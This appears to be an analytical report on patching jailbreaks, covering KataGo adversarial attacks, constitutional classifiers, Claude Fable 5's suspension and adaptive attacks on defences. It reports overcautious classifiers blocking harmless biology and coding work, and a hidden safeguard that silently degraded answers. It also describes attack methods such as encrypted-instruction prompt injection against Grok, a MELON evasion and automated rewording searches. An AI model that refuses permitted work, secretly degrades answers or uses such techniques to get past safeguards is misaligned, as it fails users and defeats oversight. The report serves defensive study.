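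The 5% figure also slightly understates the attacker's relative effort, because the victim's total includes all of KataGo's training from before the experiment. The patch took about 6,600 processor-days, including the training of the original adversary and the eight adversaries used to train against. The atari adversary took 1,401, about a fifth of that. This ratio seems a fairer measure of what it takes to undo a patch, and it still favours the attacker.

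The defence also made KataGo weaker in ordinary play, though both the final network and the one it started from are clearly superhuman. When both used 4,096 visits, the final network was 107 Elo points weaker, and the starting network won 66% of their games. The starting network had taken 77% as much compute to train.

### A different kind of network

Wu had suspected that KataGo's convolutional network caused the vulnerability, so for their third patch the researchers trained a new program from scratch with a vision transformer instead. *Vision transformer*, the project page about the program, reports that it won two of three games against professionals at 65,536 visits.

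The original adversary won 2.5% of games against the new program at 512 visits without further training, and a retrained version won 78% at 65,536 visits. Training these adversaries took 393% and 467% as much compute as training the new program. The percentages are this high only because the researchers had trained the new program for just 563 processor-days. The retraining alone took 409 processor-days, or 73% of the victim's training compute. That is a much larger share than in the KataGo results, although training the victim for longer would have changed the ratio.

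Distance across the board can't be the whole problem, because the program also misjudged a ring on a board of 11 lines by 11. Tseng and colleagues built a position on that board with a ring that Black was winning, and at 512 visits the program gave White a 79.9% chance. When they changed one stone to break the ring, its estimate for White fell to 1.7%, which was about right. With 2,048 visits, the program got the original position right too. The network's 16 layers may still be too few to take in a ring on a full-sized board, and a much deeper transformer might do better.

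Having mostly ruled out convolution, Tseng and colleagues suggest that the cause may be how these programs train. A program that plays only itself faces an opponent with the same blind spots. If neither side can attack a ring, the program is never penalized for building one, so training doesn't correct the habit. This explanation is plausible, but the main evidence for it is that another one failed, and the researchers also leave open that the fault lies in deep learning more generally.

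Self-play also does more to explain why the weakness arose than why it persisted. In the nine-round experiment, KataGo faced an opponent that attacked its rings in almost a fifth of its games, but it still lost when the rings had a slightly different shape. The variants are nearly the same to a human, and a player who could beat one could almost certainly beat the rest. KataGo seems to have learned to handle separate kinds of ring fight without learning the simple idea that connects them.

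The researchers suggest training against a varied population of opponents, which might find such weaknesses without anyone knowing about them first. They also suggest letting the defender keep learning while an attacker practises on it. Most of their tests kept the defender frozen, which gives the attacker time that a watchful developer might not allow.

### How much harder the attacks became

The gains were clearest at high visit counts. The original adversary won 72% of its games against the unpatched KataGo network at 10 million visits. None of the adversaries trained against the patched networks won that often, even at 65,536 visits.

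The patches achieved much less at low visits. After 500 processor-days of training, under 2% of its victim's total, the atari adversary was winning more than 60% of games at 256 visits. It reached that point sooner than the original adversary had learned to exploit the unpatched network. Reaching the same win rate at 1,024 visits took slightly more than four times as much computing power, largely because KataGo's own search adds computation to each training game. An owner with enough computing power to run KataGo with a lot of search therefore also increases the amount an attacker needs.

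Patched KataGo was still less reliable than humans against the cyclic attacks. An amateur can defend against any of them almost every time by capturing the group inside the ring before the ring itself is in danger.

### KataGo since May 2024

The latest network Tseng and colleagues tested was from May 2024. That month KataGo's developers began releasing networks of a larger design, which the team did not attack because it would have had to rework its software first.

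In summer 2026 KataGo switched to a new design based on transformers. *Transformers are here*, an announcement from AI Sensei, which analyses Go games with KataGo, reports significantly stronger analysis at about the same speed, with fewer mistakes in complicated fights. These improvements in ordinary play are weak evidence of better resistance to attacks. When the researchers trained their own transformer program, it became more vulnerable to the original adversary as it grew stronger. They also cite ResTNet, another team's hybrid of convolution and transformer, which handled positions from the original attack better than a similar convolutional network but still got some wrong.

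The current KataGo is probably safe from the 2022 adversary and from the others whose games were used to train it. It is unclear whether it could withstand an adversary trained against it, but the record of earlier patches gives little reason to expect that it could.

### The exploit and its class

Disclosure made specific exploits nearly useless but did not eliminate the class they belonged to. Each time KataGo trained on an adversary's games, that adversary, with the particular shapes it relied on, went from winning most of its games to winning almost none. After every patch, however, other attacks could still make the program lose a ring of stones.

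As with the cyclic attack on Leela Zero, the weakness behind the gift attack was present in more networks than the exploit could beat. The gift adversary won no games against the June 2022 network, even at four visits, although it had taken under a tenth as much computing power to train. But after the disclosure, Wu found that older KataGo networks also misevaluated the gift positions. Cyclic attacks transfer better between networks. The ninth adversary from the alternating experiment had never trained against the December 2023 network, yet it won 66% of games against it at 256 visits and 36% at 4,096. Training that adversary took about 22% as much computing power as training the network.

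People can also reproduce these attacks, with varying difficulty. Pelrine needed more than 20 attempts to reproduce the late-2023 cyclic attack against the December network at 512 visits. With the large-ring version, he succeeded on his third attempt, at 4,096 visits. The patch had not blocked this easier version, and a person could use it once someone had found it.

The two new adversaries trained against the nine-round KataGo show roughly how much it helps an attacker to know the class of attack. One started from the early copy, which had not learned to use rings, and needed another 1,237 processor-days of training to win 81% of its games at 512 visits. The other started from the original cyclic adversary, which KataGo had already learned to beat, and needed only 211 to win 91%. Even after the patch, starting from the old exploit saved an attacker about five-sixths of the computation needed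 to make a new one.

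## How developers close a reported jailbreak

Wu patched KataGo by retraining the network that plays the game, and his first patch took months to have much effect. A company that runs a language model on its own computers can respond faster, without retraining the model. It can filter requests and answers to block a jailbreak, or ban people who use the jailbreak.

### Retraining, filters and bans

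Retraining the model is usually the slowest repair. Developers can add examples of the new jailbreak to the training that teaches the model to refuse dangerous requests. But the same network does all the model's other work, so they have to check that it hasn't become worse at something else or started refusing harmless questions. The new refusals may also not last long. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) note in *Rapid Response* that attackers publicly broke one of the best methods of this kind within hours of its release.

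A safety classifier is a separate AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. Because it is used only for this, a developer can retrain it without changing the model it protects. However, the developer has to pay to run it on every conversation, and it blocks some harmless requests by mistake.

Banning an account is quicker still, and the developer can do it without understanding the jailbreak. However, the method still works for everyone else, and the banned user may come back under another name. The developer also has to notice the attack. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the company keeps all traffic with its most capable models for 30 days, partly to catch new jailbreaks and attacks that run across many requests. Anthropic acknowledges that this policy causes real problems with its business customers.

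### Patching from a single example

Peng and colleagues tested how well a developer can defend against a kind of jailbreak after seeing one example of it. They used six known kinds of jailbreak and three language models, each guarded by a classifier that reads the user's request first. For each kind, they gave a successful example to another language model and had it try a thousand times to write similar attacks on other forbidden topics. They retrained the classifier on these variants and harmless requests, then adjusted its threshold to keep the refusal rate the same.

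After this patch, new attacks of the same six kinds succeeded less than 1/240 as often as before. Altered forms of each attack that the classifier had never seen succeeded less than 1/15 as often. When the classifier trained only on the original examples, repeated many times, about 12% of all the test attacks got through, compared with 1.3% when it trained on the full set of generated variants.

The type of patch also mattered. In another version, a language model wrote text-matching rules to catch the reported attacks. The rules worked well against other attacks of the same kind but much less well against altered ones, similar to how KataGo learned to defend particular shapes of ring.

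The fifteenfold reduction probably overstates how well such a patch would work in practice. The researchers chose the altered attacks in advance, so the test didn't include an adaptive attacker probing the patched classifier for gaps. They also assumed that the developer could recognise a successful jailbreak afterward, which depends on good monitoring.

Peng and colleagues point out that a fast patch helps most when an attacker needs a long series of exchanges, rather than a single answer, to do serious harm.

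### Constitutional classifiers

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has built its main defence around classifiers that it can retrain from written rules. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) describes the first version, in which one classifier checked the user's request and another checked the model's answer. The rules, called a "constitution", list what users may and may not ask for. A language model uses them to generate training examples, so when a new threat appears, the developer can change the rules and generate new examples.

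*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) reports that the first version of the classifiers increased computing costs by 23% and refused 0.38% of real queries. It also reports that attackers could get around them by scattering a forbidden request through harmless-looking material, or by having the model disguise its answer so that it looked innocent to anyone who hadn't seen the question.

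Jailbreaks that make a model decode a request and disguise its answer also make it perform worse. Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% of questions correctly on a difficult science test without any disguise, but only 32.3% under one such attack and 49% under another. The gap between the two attacks worried the researchers because it suggested that attackers could find methods that reduced the model's performance less.

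The developers fixed this with an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the question. It was harder to fool but used 50% more compute than the older pair of classifiers. To reduce this, they first ran a classifier that needed less compute and sent only suspicious conversations to the exchange classifier. In the final version, the first stage is a linear probe, a simple formula applied to the guarded model's internal activity while it writes. The model already produces this activity, so the probe adds almost no compute.

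The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage. For those conversations, the system calculates

z = 0.55 · z(probe) + 0.45 · z(classifier)

where each z is a raw score that rises with the apparent danger. It blocks the conversation if the combined score is too high.

People paid to attack each system tried to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The researchers counted a jailbreak as serious if it produced answers to more than five of the eight with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

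| System | Computing cost (older pair = 100) | Serious jailbreaks found | Attempts | Real queries refused |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Older pair of classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found only one serious jailbreak, which took 30 hours to find. Nobody found a jailbreak that worked on all eight questions. The most impressive result is the saving in cost. The difference in robustness between the last three systems is based on eight jailbreaks in total, and the questions and payments changed between some of the tests.

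The new design also reduced refusals by less than the headline comparison suggests. The researchers compare its 0.05% with the first version's 0.38%, but their own rebuilt version of the older pair refused only 0.073%, so most of the improvement came before the new design.

### Claude Fable 5 and the safety margin

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released one model under two names. Claude Mythos 5 went only to vetted organisations, mainly to help them find flaws in important software before criminals did. Claude Fable 5 was open to the public but had classifiers covering cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and attempts to copy the model's abilities. When one of these classifiers fires in Anthropic's apps, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user gets a notice.

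The cybersecurity safeguard follows the design that Cunningham and colleagues described, with a probe in front of a larger classifier. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company trained the safeguard on examples of harmful requests, then repeatedly attacked it with automated systems and added those attacks to the training data. Tseng and colleagues tried the same cycle of attack and retraining with KataGo.

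Before Anthropic released the model, a bug bounty, which pays outside testers to report weaknesses, produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours. But the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, took only a few hours to find a jailbreak that worked on single questions about cyberattacks. After about two more days, its testers could sometimes get the model through several steps of an attack, but couldn't reliably get it through a complete one. They were still working on this when the model was released.

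Anthropic hadn't expected the classifiers to be perfect. It tried to limit the damage with a *safety margin*, which means blocking many requests that are probably harmless so that fewer dangerous ones slip through. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes requests as lying along a line from safe to harmful, roughly like this:

| Position on the line | With no margin | With a safety margin |
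|---|---|---|
| Clearly safe | Fable answers | Fable answers |
| Probably safe | Fable answers | Classifier blocks |
| Could be defence or attack, such as finding a software flaw | Classifier blocks | Classifier blocks |
| Clearly harmful, such as building a chain of exploits | Classifier blocks | Classifier blocks |

A minor jailbreak gets content from the second row, or occasionally the third, past the classifier. A more serious one gets the model to help with a particular harmful task, and a universal jailbreak works for a whole class of such tasks. If the classifier also blocks a wide margin of material around the dangerous content, an attacker who gets slightly past it still has nothing dangerous, and the developer may have time to retrain it.

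Anthropic made Fable 5's margin much wider than in any earlier release. This left more harmless things to "jailbreak", so it was harder to tell from a bypass alone whether anything had gone badly wrong.

The margin also made the model less useful. Anthropic's early data showed that its classifiers fired in fewer than 5% of sessions, but they fired far more often for certain kinds of work. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some test prompts or sent them to Opus 4.8. On ProgramBench, a programming test, the fallback rate was 100%.

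### Two reported jailbreaks

The first public claim of a jailbreak came soon after the release, when Pliny the Liberator, a well-known jailbreaker, posted screenshots of answers on sensitive subjects, including cybersecurity and explosives, and claimed to have "liberated" the model.

Anthropic disputed the reported jailbreak of Fable 5. Its spokesperson told SecurityWeek (*Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*) that Pliny had coaxed the model past its own refusals, which is possible with nearly all language models, but hadn't defeated the separate classifiers. The company also concluded that some of the answers hadn't come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information that was already public. Anthropic was judging its own product, but the distinction between refusals and classifiers is real, because getting past a model's trained refusals doesn't switch off a classifier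 that runs separately.

The second report came from researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors. They had found a way to prompt Fable 5 into identifying several software flaws and, in one case, writing code that showed how to exploit one. Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, report that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding during a call with White House officials about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy did so that day, adding that he was also worried about the hacking abilities of other companies' models.

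Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning.

Accounts of 12 June differ. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the company received a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take both models down because of a national security threat, and no further details.

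The formal order arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It used export controls to bar all foreign nationals, including those inside the United States and Anthropic's own employees, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone that night.

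### Whether the jailbreak was dangerous

Anthropic mainly argued that the jailbreak gave attackers nothing new. In its tests, many weaker models, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. Every model it tested, even the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could also produce the one demonstration of an exploit. Anthropic therefore classed the technique as a minor jailbreak that gave access only to routine defensive work. It warned that if the government applied the same standard to every company, recalling models over findings like this would stop nearly all new releases.

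Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, reached a similar view after Anthropic showed her the Amazon report. She told Axios that the researchers had asked questions defenders normally ask, and that AI models need to answer them for defenders to keep up with attackers.

The government was also unhappy with how Anthropic had responded. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had dismissed the risk and refused to fix the jailbreak (Semafor, *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*). A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the government would never have issued the order if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access. According to Fortune (2026), senior officials told Politico that export controls were a last resort after hours of asking the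 company to cooperate. Officials also regarded Amazon's findings as proof of a national security concern, according to a summary of Politico's reporting by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

Some of that concern predated the jailbreak. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that Anthropic had expanded access to an earlier Mythos model beyond the list officials approved, including to a South Korean telecommunications firm the administration suspected of links to China. The National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. So the jailbreak may have triggered the order without being the only reason for it.

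Anthropic and the officials were partly judging different things. Anthropic measured what the technique had produced, while the officials worried about the model behind the classifiers. One official told Axios that other models weren't national security threats because none reached the level of Mythos. Anthropic's evidence about what the technique produced is strong, since it could get the same results from models that were already public.

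The officials' worry was still reasonable, because a narrow jailbreak can be developed into a broader one. The UK institute had extended a different jailbreak from single questions to several steps of an attack in about two days. But Amazon's report alone couldn't show whether its technique would extend similarly. Testers would have needed time to find out, and the order came only a day after Jassy's call to Bessent.

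### The patch and its price

Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington that weekend, but the talks had stalled by the following Tuesday. While the controls were in place, the company trained a new classifier aimed at the behaviour described in Amazon's report. On 26 June the government let a group of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available again the next day.

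Anthropic reports that the new classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. In the remaining cases, the company expects that the answers won't be detailed enough to help an attacker. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

The 99% applies to the technique that Amazon reported, and is little evidence of how the classifier would do against someone who adapted that technique. Anthropic had the classifier ready within 18 days of the order and spent some of that time negotiating and reviewing evidence, so 18 days is a rough upper limit on how long such a patch takes.

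The patch increased false alarms for users. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reports that Anthropic admitted the classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic gave no figure for the increase. If Moussouris is right about what the researchers had asked, some of the increase was unavoidable, because a classifier can't reliably block a request from an attacker while allowing the same request from a defender.

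Narrowing a classifier again can take longer than widening it. Fable 5 launched with almost all biology questions blocked, including many about everyday health. Anthropic then spent several weeks rewriting the biology classifier's rules, consulting experts, generating new training data and testing the result. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced the change on 7 August, nearly two months after the launch. In the company's tests, the change cut the number of biology-related requests sent to a weaker model by about 85%, though those with both helpful and dangerous uses were still sent there.

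### Safeguards that users cannot see

Developers also have advantages that depend on secrecy. When a classifier visibly blocks a request, the attacker learns that the attempt failed, and can gradually work out what the classifier lets through by changing the request a little and trying again. Software developers who connect to Fable 5 directly learn even more, because a blocked request comes back with the category of the refusal.

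Fable 5 launched with one safeguard that gave users no sign when it was acting. *Behold Mythos!* reports that the model degraded its answers to prompts about building cutting-edge AI. Anthropic wanted to avoid helping other companies build the most advanced language models, which might carry similar risks without similar precautions. It had publicly described the safeguard in the model's system card.

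Anthropic reversed this within days, and by 11 June it had revised the system card to describe a visible safeguard that would hand flagged requests to an Opus model, as its other safeguards did. The software developer Simon Willison quotes the explanation from Anthropic's account for developers: "Visible safeguards can be probed, so they have to be robust". Making them robust takes time, whereas an invisible safeguard could be narrower, and Anthropic could release it quickly with very few false positives. The company now called choosing an invisible safeguard "the wrong tradeoff" and said users should be able to see when a safeguard acts.

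Anthropic's original reasoning makes sense for security. If attackers don't know when they have failed, they can't easily improve, so a fairly weak safeguard may work for a while. But honest users also wouldn't know when the system had flagged their work by mistake. A researcher might blame the model for a poor answer, or build on the answer without realising anything was wrong. The secret probably wouldn't have lasted anyway, since people could compare Fable 5's answers with those of other models on the same subject.

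Even when safeguards are visible, developers still have some secrets, such as how they turn a reported attack into training data. Peng and colleagues warn that attackers who learn the details of a rapid response system may be able to design attacks that exploit its weaknesses.

### Bug bounties and private reports

A developer can patch a jailbreak before the public learns of it only if the finder tells the developer first. Bug bounties encourage this by paying for private reports. The finder submits a working example, and the developer confirms it and can then train a classifier on the example and its variants. If the developer hosts the model itself, attackers can't study the fix the way they studied WordPress's.

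Peng and colleagues note that bounties work best if most people who find jailbreaks mean well and use methods similar to those of malicious attackers. A malicious attacker with an unusual method has no reason to submit it.

Anthropic collects jailbreak reports through several programmes. Before Fable 5's release, the security company Gray Swan hosted a private contest to jailbreak the model and a public one to jailbreak Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards. The public contest had received about 100,000 attempts by 5 June. When Fable 5 returned in July, Anthropic opened another channel for reporting cybersecurity jailbreaks on HackerOne, a site that handles such reports. It also began creating a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock and proposed a severity scale to help decide which reports need the fastest response.

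A bounty that yields nothing is only weak evidence that a model is safe. The bounty for Fable 5 ran for more than 1,000 hours without producing a universal jailbreak, but the UK institute then made progress towards one in a brief test. Cunningham and colleagues report a similar result for an earlier system. No participant in their bounty found a universal jailbreak for the version with two classifiers in sequence, but expert testers outside the programme did, using automated tools and considerable effort.

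Private reporting can also fail after a finder has done everything the developer would want. Amazon promptly told Anthropic about the jailbreak it had found, and Anthropic could have worked on a patch without outside pressure. But once Jassy told the government, Anthropic lost control of the timing. The jailbreak had given Amazon's researchers no dangerous ability that weaker models lacked, yet news of it was part of the reason a major product went offline for more than two weeks. Anthropic has since promised to tell the government about significant jailbreaks itself and to share the safeguards it builds in response, so that officials can test them independently.

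## What a jailbreak is worth after disclosure

Since Anthropic's patch, the exact technique Amazon reported is worth very little against Fable 5. Other jailbreaks have kept much more of their value after disclosure. A variant may get past the patch, or the same technique may work on another company's model. The target may also be an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, so the developer can't change the copies people already have.

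### Blocking a known jailbreak

Developers are good at blocking a particular jailbreak once they have an example of it. OpenAI's system card for its GPT-5.6 models (2026) describes an automated search for universal jailbreaks that used over 700,000 GPU hours. The best one hardly affected the model's abilities. With blocking off, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 83.0% of a set of cybersecurity tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it. With the early safeguards on, the jailbreak still let an attacker solve 10.0% of the tasks. OpenAI then strengthened the safeguards, and the figure fell to zero.

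A patch can be cleaner still when the weakness is in the ordinary software around the model. ChatGPT has an optional Lockdown Mode for people who handle sensitive information, which restricts web browsing and other outside connections so that a prompt injection has fewer ways to steal data. TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment* (2026) describes how the security firm Check Point bypassed it. ChatGPT shows previews of web pages in a sandbox, an area walled off from the rest of the application. ChatGPT blocked direct attempts to open new windows, but the sandbox's permissions still allowed popups, which opened outside the sandbox. Check Point told OpenAI, which disabled the bypass by adding safeguards on its own servers, so users didn't have to install anything.

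Reporting an exploit to the developer doesn't protect users unless the developer fixes it. Rony Utevsky, a researcher at the security firm Adversa, found a way to make Elon Musk's chatbot Grok leak users' chats and personal information. The attacker puts encrypted instructions on a web page, along with the key. When a user asks Grok to summarise the page, Grok decrypts and follows the instructions, sending the user's data to an address the attacker controls. Filters that scan the page as plain text miss the attack because they don't decrypt the instructions. According to SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026), Grok's developer learned of the weakness in June, but Grok was still leaking data in August.

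The Lockdown Mode bypass depended on a permission that engineers could correct, while the Grok attack depends on the model decoding text and acting on it, which honest users also want it to do. That probably made Grok harder to fix, but two cases aren't enough to tell whether the fix was difficult or the developer was slow. Grok's developer might also have limited the damage without changing the model, for example by restricting outgoing connections, as Lockdown Mode does.

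### Attacks that adapt to the defence

A defence that stops every known attack may still fail against an attacker who studies it. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The developers of most of these defences had reported that attacks almost never succeeded, but they had usually tried a fixed list of old attacks or run a general-purpose attack program without adjusting it to the defence.

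The researchers didn't need a new kind of attack. They used a loop that proposes some prompts, scores how close each comes to succeeding, keeps the best and uses them to propose better ones. They ran it in four ways:

- **Gradients.** The attacker uses the model's internal calculations to estimate which changes of wording will help.
- **Reinforcement learning.** A language model writes attacks and trains on its own successes.
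- **Search.** A language model rewrites the most promising prompts over many generations.
- **People.** More than 500 participants in an online contest tried to break the defences by hand.

For each defence, the researchers chose the method they thought most likely to work.

| Kind of defence | Defence | Success rate of adaptive attack |
|---|---|---:|
| Extra wording in the prompt | Spotlighting | over 95% |
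| | Prompt Sandwiching | over 95% |
| | RPO | 98% |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers | 100% |
| | StruQ | 100% |
| | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Separate filter | Protect AI | over 90% |
| | PromptGuard | over 90% |
| | Model Armor | over 90% |
| | PIGuard | 71% |
| Hidden test | Data Sentinel | bypassed in every case |
| | MELON | 76%, later 95% |

MetaSecAlign's measured robustness depends heavily on the choice of test. Its developers reported that attacks from a fixed set succeeded 2% of the time. But new attacks beat the model, which had trained on examples of attacks, much as new attacks had beaten KataGo after it trained on rings.

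The two figures for MELON give a rough idea of what secrecy is worth to a defender. MELON runs the model twice, once on the user's real request and once on a harmless request to summarise the material the model has retrieved. If the model tries to take the same action both times, the instruction must have come from the material rather than the user, and MELON raises an alarm. This works best if attackers don't know about the second run. The search attack beat MELON 76% of the time without any information about how it worked. When the researchers gave the search attack a full description, it quickly began adding a note telling the model to ignore the malicious instructions if it was only summarising. Its success rate rose to 95%, so secrecy had helped MELON, though the defence was weak even when its method was secret.

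People were still the best attackers. On a selection of the tests, hundreds of contestants collectively broke every defence, while automated search succeeded 69% of the time. But a typical contestant might not beat automated search.

Nasr and colleagues wanted to know whether the defences could withstand a determined attacker, so they didn't limit computing power or measure the cost of each break. When attacking a filter, their search also received its confidence score after each attempt, which makes it much easier to improve a prompt. Someone attacking a commercial chatbot would normally have less information. The study didn't cover the newer classifiers that guard the most capable models.

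Tests from 2026 suggest that newer models resist adaptive attacks much better, though still imperfectly. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) tried four kinds of automated attack on Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, and two of them on the later Fable 5.1. The attacks covered up to 7,826 harmful requests, and an attempt counted as a success only if at least four of five AI judges rated the answer harmful.

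| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Fixed disguises, such as codes and role-play | 0.17% | 0.04% | not tested |
| One persuasive rewording | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Repeated rewriting after refusals | 7.66% | 4.70% | not tested |
| Search through a tree of rewordings | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |

(The tests of repeated rewriting covered only some of the topics.)

The well-known disguises are nearly useless against these models. Researchers also published the tree search in 2024, but it still works at least 5% of the time. Developers can train a model against a fixed disguise, but a search method writes new prompts for each target. A public method for making jailbreaks can therefore stay useful long after developers have blocked the jailbreaks it first produced.

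About half of the tree search's apparent successes against Fable 5 came at the first step. Attacks succeeded less often overall against Fable 5 in large part because it often gave no answer. It replied to 56% of the persuasive rewordings and tree-search prompts, compared with 91% for Opus 4.8. When Franco counted only the attempts that got a reply, tree search succeeded about 10% of the time against both models.

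These percentages can't be compared directly with those in *The Attacker Moves Second*, which used different tasks and much stronger attacks. Franco's tests also left out the output filters and monitoring of a commercial product, so success rates against such a product would probably be lower. Most of the successes were answers to single requests, which falls far short of a universal jailbreak.

### The cost of a replacement

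How much a patch hurts an attacker depends on how quickly the attacker can find another jailbreak. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) compares two leading models released six months apart. The institute's testers found a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in both. The first took an expert ten minutes, because a publicly known technique still worked. The second took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new technique.

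Safeguards have improved much less in areas other than biological misuse. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the institute's work, Davies (2025) describes a model that took about five hours to break on biological misuse but about ten minutes on other harmful subjects. His team had broken every model it had tried, though the time needed for the latest models ranged from half an hour to five hours across developers. Davies calls time a "pretty rough metric". He attributes most of the improvement to companies' investment in safeguards, since more capable models were only slightly harder to break.

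It is hard to say whether the effort has kept rising since then. The Decoder reports that in 2026 the institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It worked on every malicious cybersecurity request OpenAI had supplied, including multi-step tasks. OpenAI updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from checking whether the final version was effective.

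The institute and OpenAI went through several rounds of attack and repair on GPT-5.6. According to OpenAI, the institute found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round, often within hours. OpenAI worked to reproduce and block each one before the launch, but the institute expects more testing to find similar ones. This is the clearest evidence from a current commercial system that a developer can remove individual jailbreaks without eliminating the class they belong to, as happened with KataGo.

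The institute's testers could read the safety monitor's reasoning and the exact wording of its rules, and they saw immediately how the classifiers had labelled each attempt. A criminal wouldn't have this help and would probably need longer. Both tests concerned hacking, so they don't show whether the seven hours for biology has gone up or down. Attackers' tools have also improved. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

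On these figures, an expert team needs between a few minutes and a day of work to replace a patched jailbreak. A patch is a much bigger setback for someone who copied the jailbreak from the internet and can't make another. The institute expects a novice to need far longer than seven hours to develop an attack like its own. Patching is therefore most effective against people who depend on published jailbreaks. It also follows that stronger safeguards make each jailbreak that is still secret more valuable to its holder, because a replacement is harder to find.

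### Other developers' models

One company's patch doesn't protect other companies' models. SC Media reports that the encryption method used against Grok has also bypassed safety rules in Google's Gemini. An attacker blocked from one model may therefore be able to use the same technique on another, even months after the first was patched.

Researchers know too little about how often this happens. In *SoK*, a survey of jailbreak research, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) criticize most evaluations for reporting only a success rate and overlooking whether an attack transfers between models. They distinguish attacks that exploit a general tendency of language models, such as helpfulness, from attacks that exploit a particular model's flaws, such as poor handling of some languages. The first kind should transfer better. But the distinction doesn't reliably predict transfer, since they put ciphers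 in the second group and the encryption trick worked on models from two companies.

Jailbreak success rates can vary a lot even between models from the same company. In Franco's tests, requests for help developing exploits succeeded 21.9% of the time against Opus 4.8 but never against Fable 5 or Fable 5.1. Fable 5 was the most vulnerable of the three to misinformation requests, which succeeded 21.7% of the time. An attacker can't assume that a technique will work on another model, although trying it usually takes very little effort.

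A new release can also revive an old technique. Persuasive rewording, another method published in 2024, worked on 0.42% of requests against Fable 5 but on 7.63% against its successor. The second test used a newer model to write the attacks, which may explain part of the increase but probably not most of it, because the success rate of tree search rose much less. Someone who keeps a list of blocked jailbreaks may therefore have good reason to retry them all on every new version.

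### Open-weight models

In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-OSS, a pair of models that anyone could download. It also offered $500,000 in a contest for researchers who found new risks in them. Dataconomy (2025) reports that Pliny the Liberator almost immediately announced a jailbreak in public, with examples on drugs, weapons and malware, instead of submitting it privately.

With a hosted model, OpenAI could have used those examples to write a patch. The UK AI Security Institute points out that developers can't patch a jailbreak in an open-weight model because they no longer host it.

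A jailbreak for such a model may therefore work indefinitely, but it isn't worth much as a secret, because anyone who runs the model on their own computer can cheaply retrain it to stop refusing and can switch off any separate monitor. The secret is worth more if somebody else runs the model, for example in a customer-service system that reads incoming email. The attacker can't change that model and so needs an exploit, which may keep working until the operator adds a filter or changes models.

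Developers could instead try to leave nothing dangerous to unlock by removing certain material from the training data. In October 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported on a test of this in open-weight protein models. The filtering worked and left other abilities mostly intact, but its effect didn't necessarily survive further training by a user.

Open-weight models also limit how long a jailbreak for a closed model stays valuable. In 2026 the institute found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at cybersecurity tasks as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. Someone who needs a certain level of hacking ability may soon get it from an open model with its safeguards removed. A secret jailbreak can therefore lose much of its value within a year even if nobody else discovers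 it.

### Anthropic's severity scale

The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale that Anthropic proposed after Fable 5's return takes account of this kind of change. The scale runs from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. It is still an early draft. An assessor scores a jailbreak on four axes:

- **Capability gain.** How far does it take attackers beyond the tools they already have?
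- **Breadth.** How many different targets or kinds of attack does it work on? A technique that works on only one software flaw scores zero.
- **Ease of weaponization.** How much effort and skill does it take to turn the technique into a working attack?
- **Discoverability.** How easily can an attacker get hold of the technique?

The sum of the scores sets a minimum level. The assessor can't lower this level but can raise it, for instance if the developer has no quick way to block the jailbreak. If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak is rated 0 and the other axes aren't scored.

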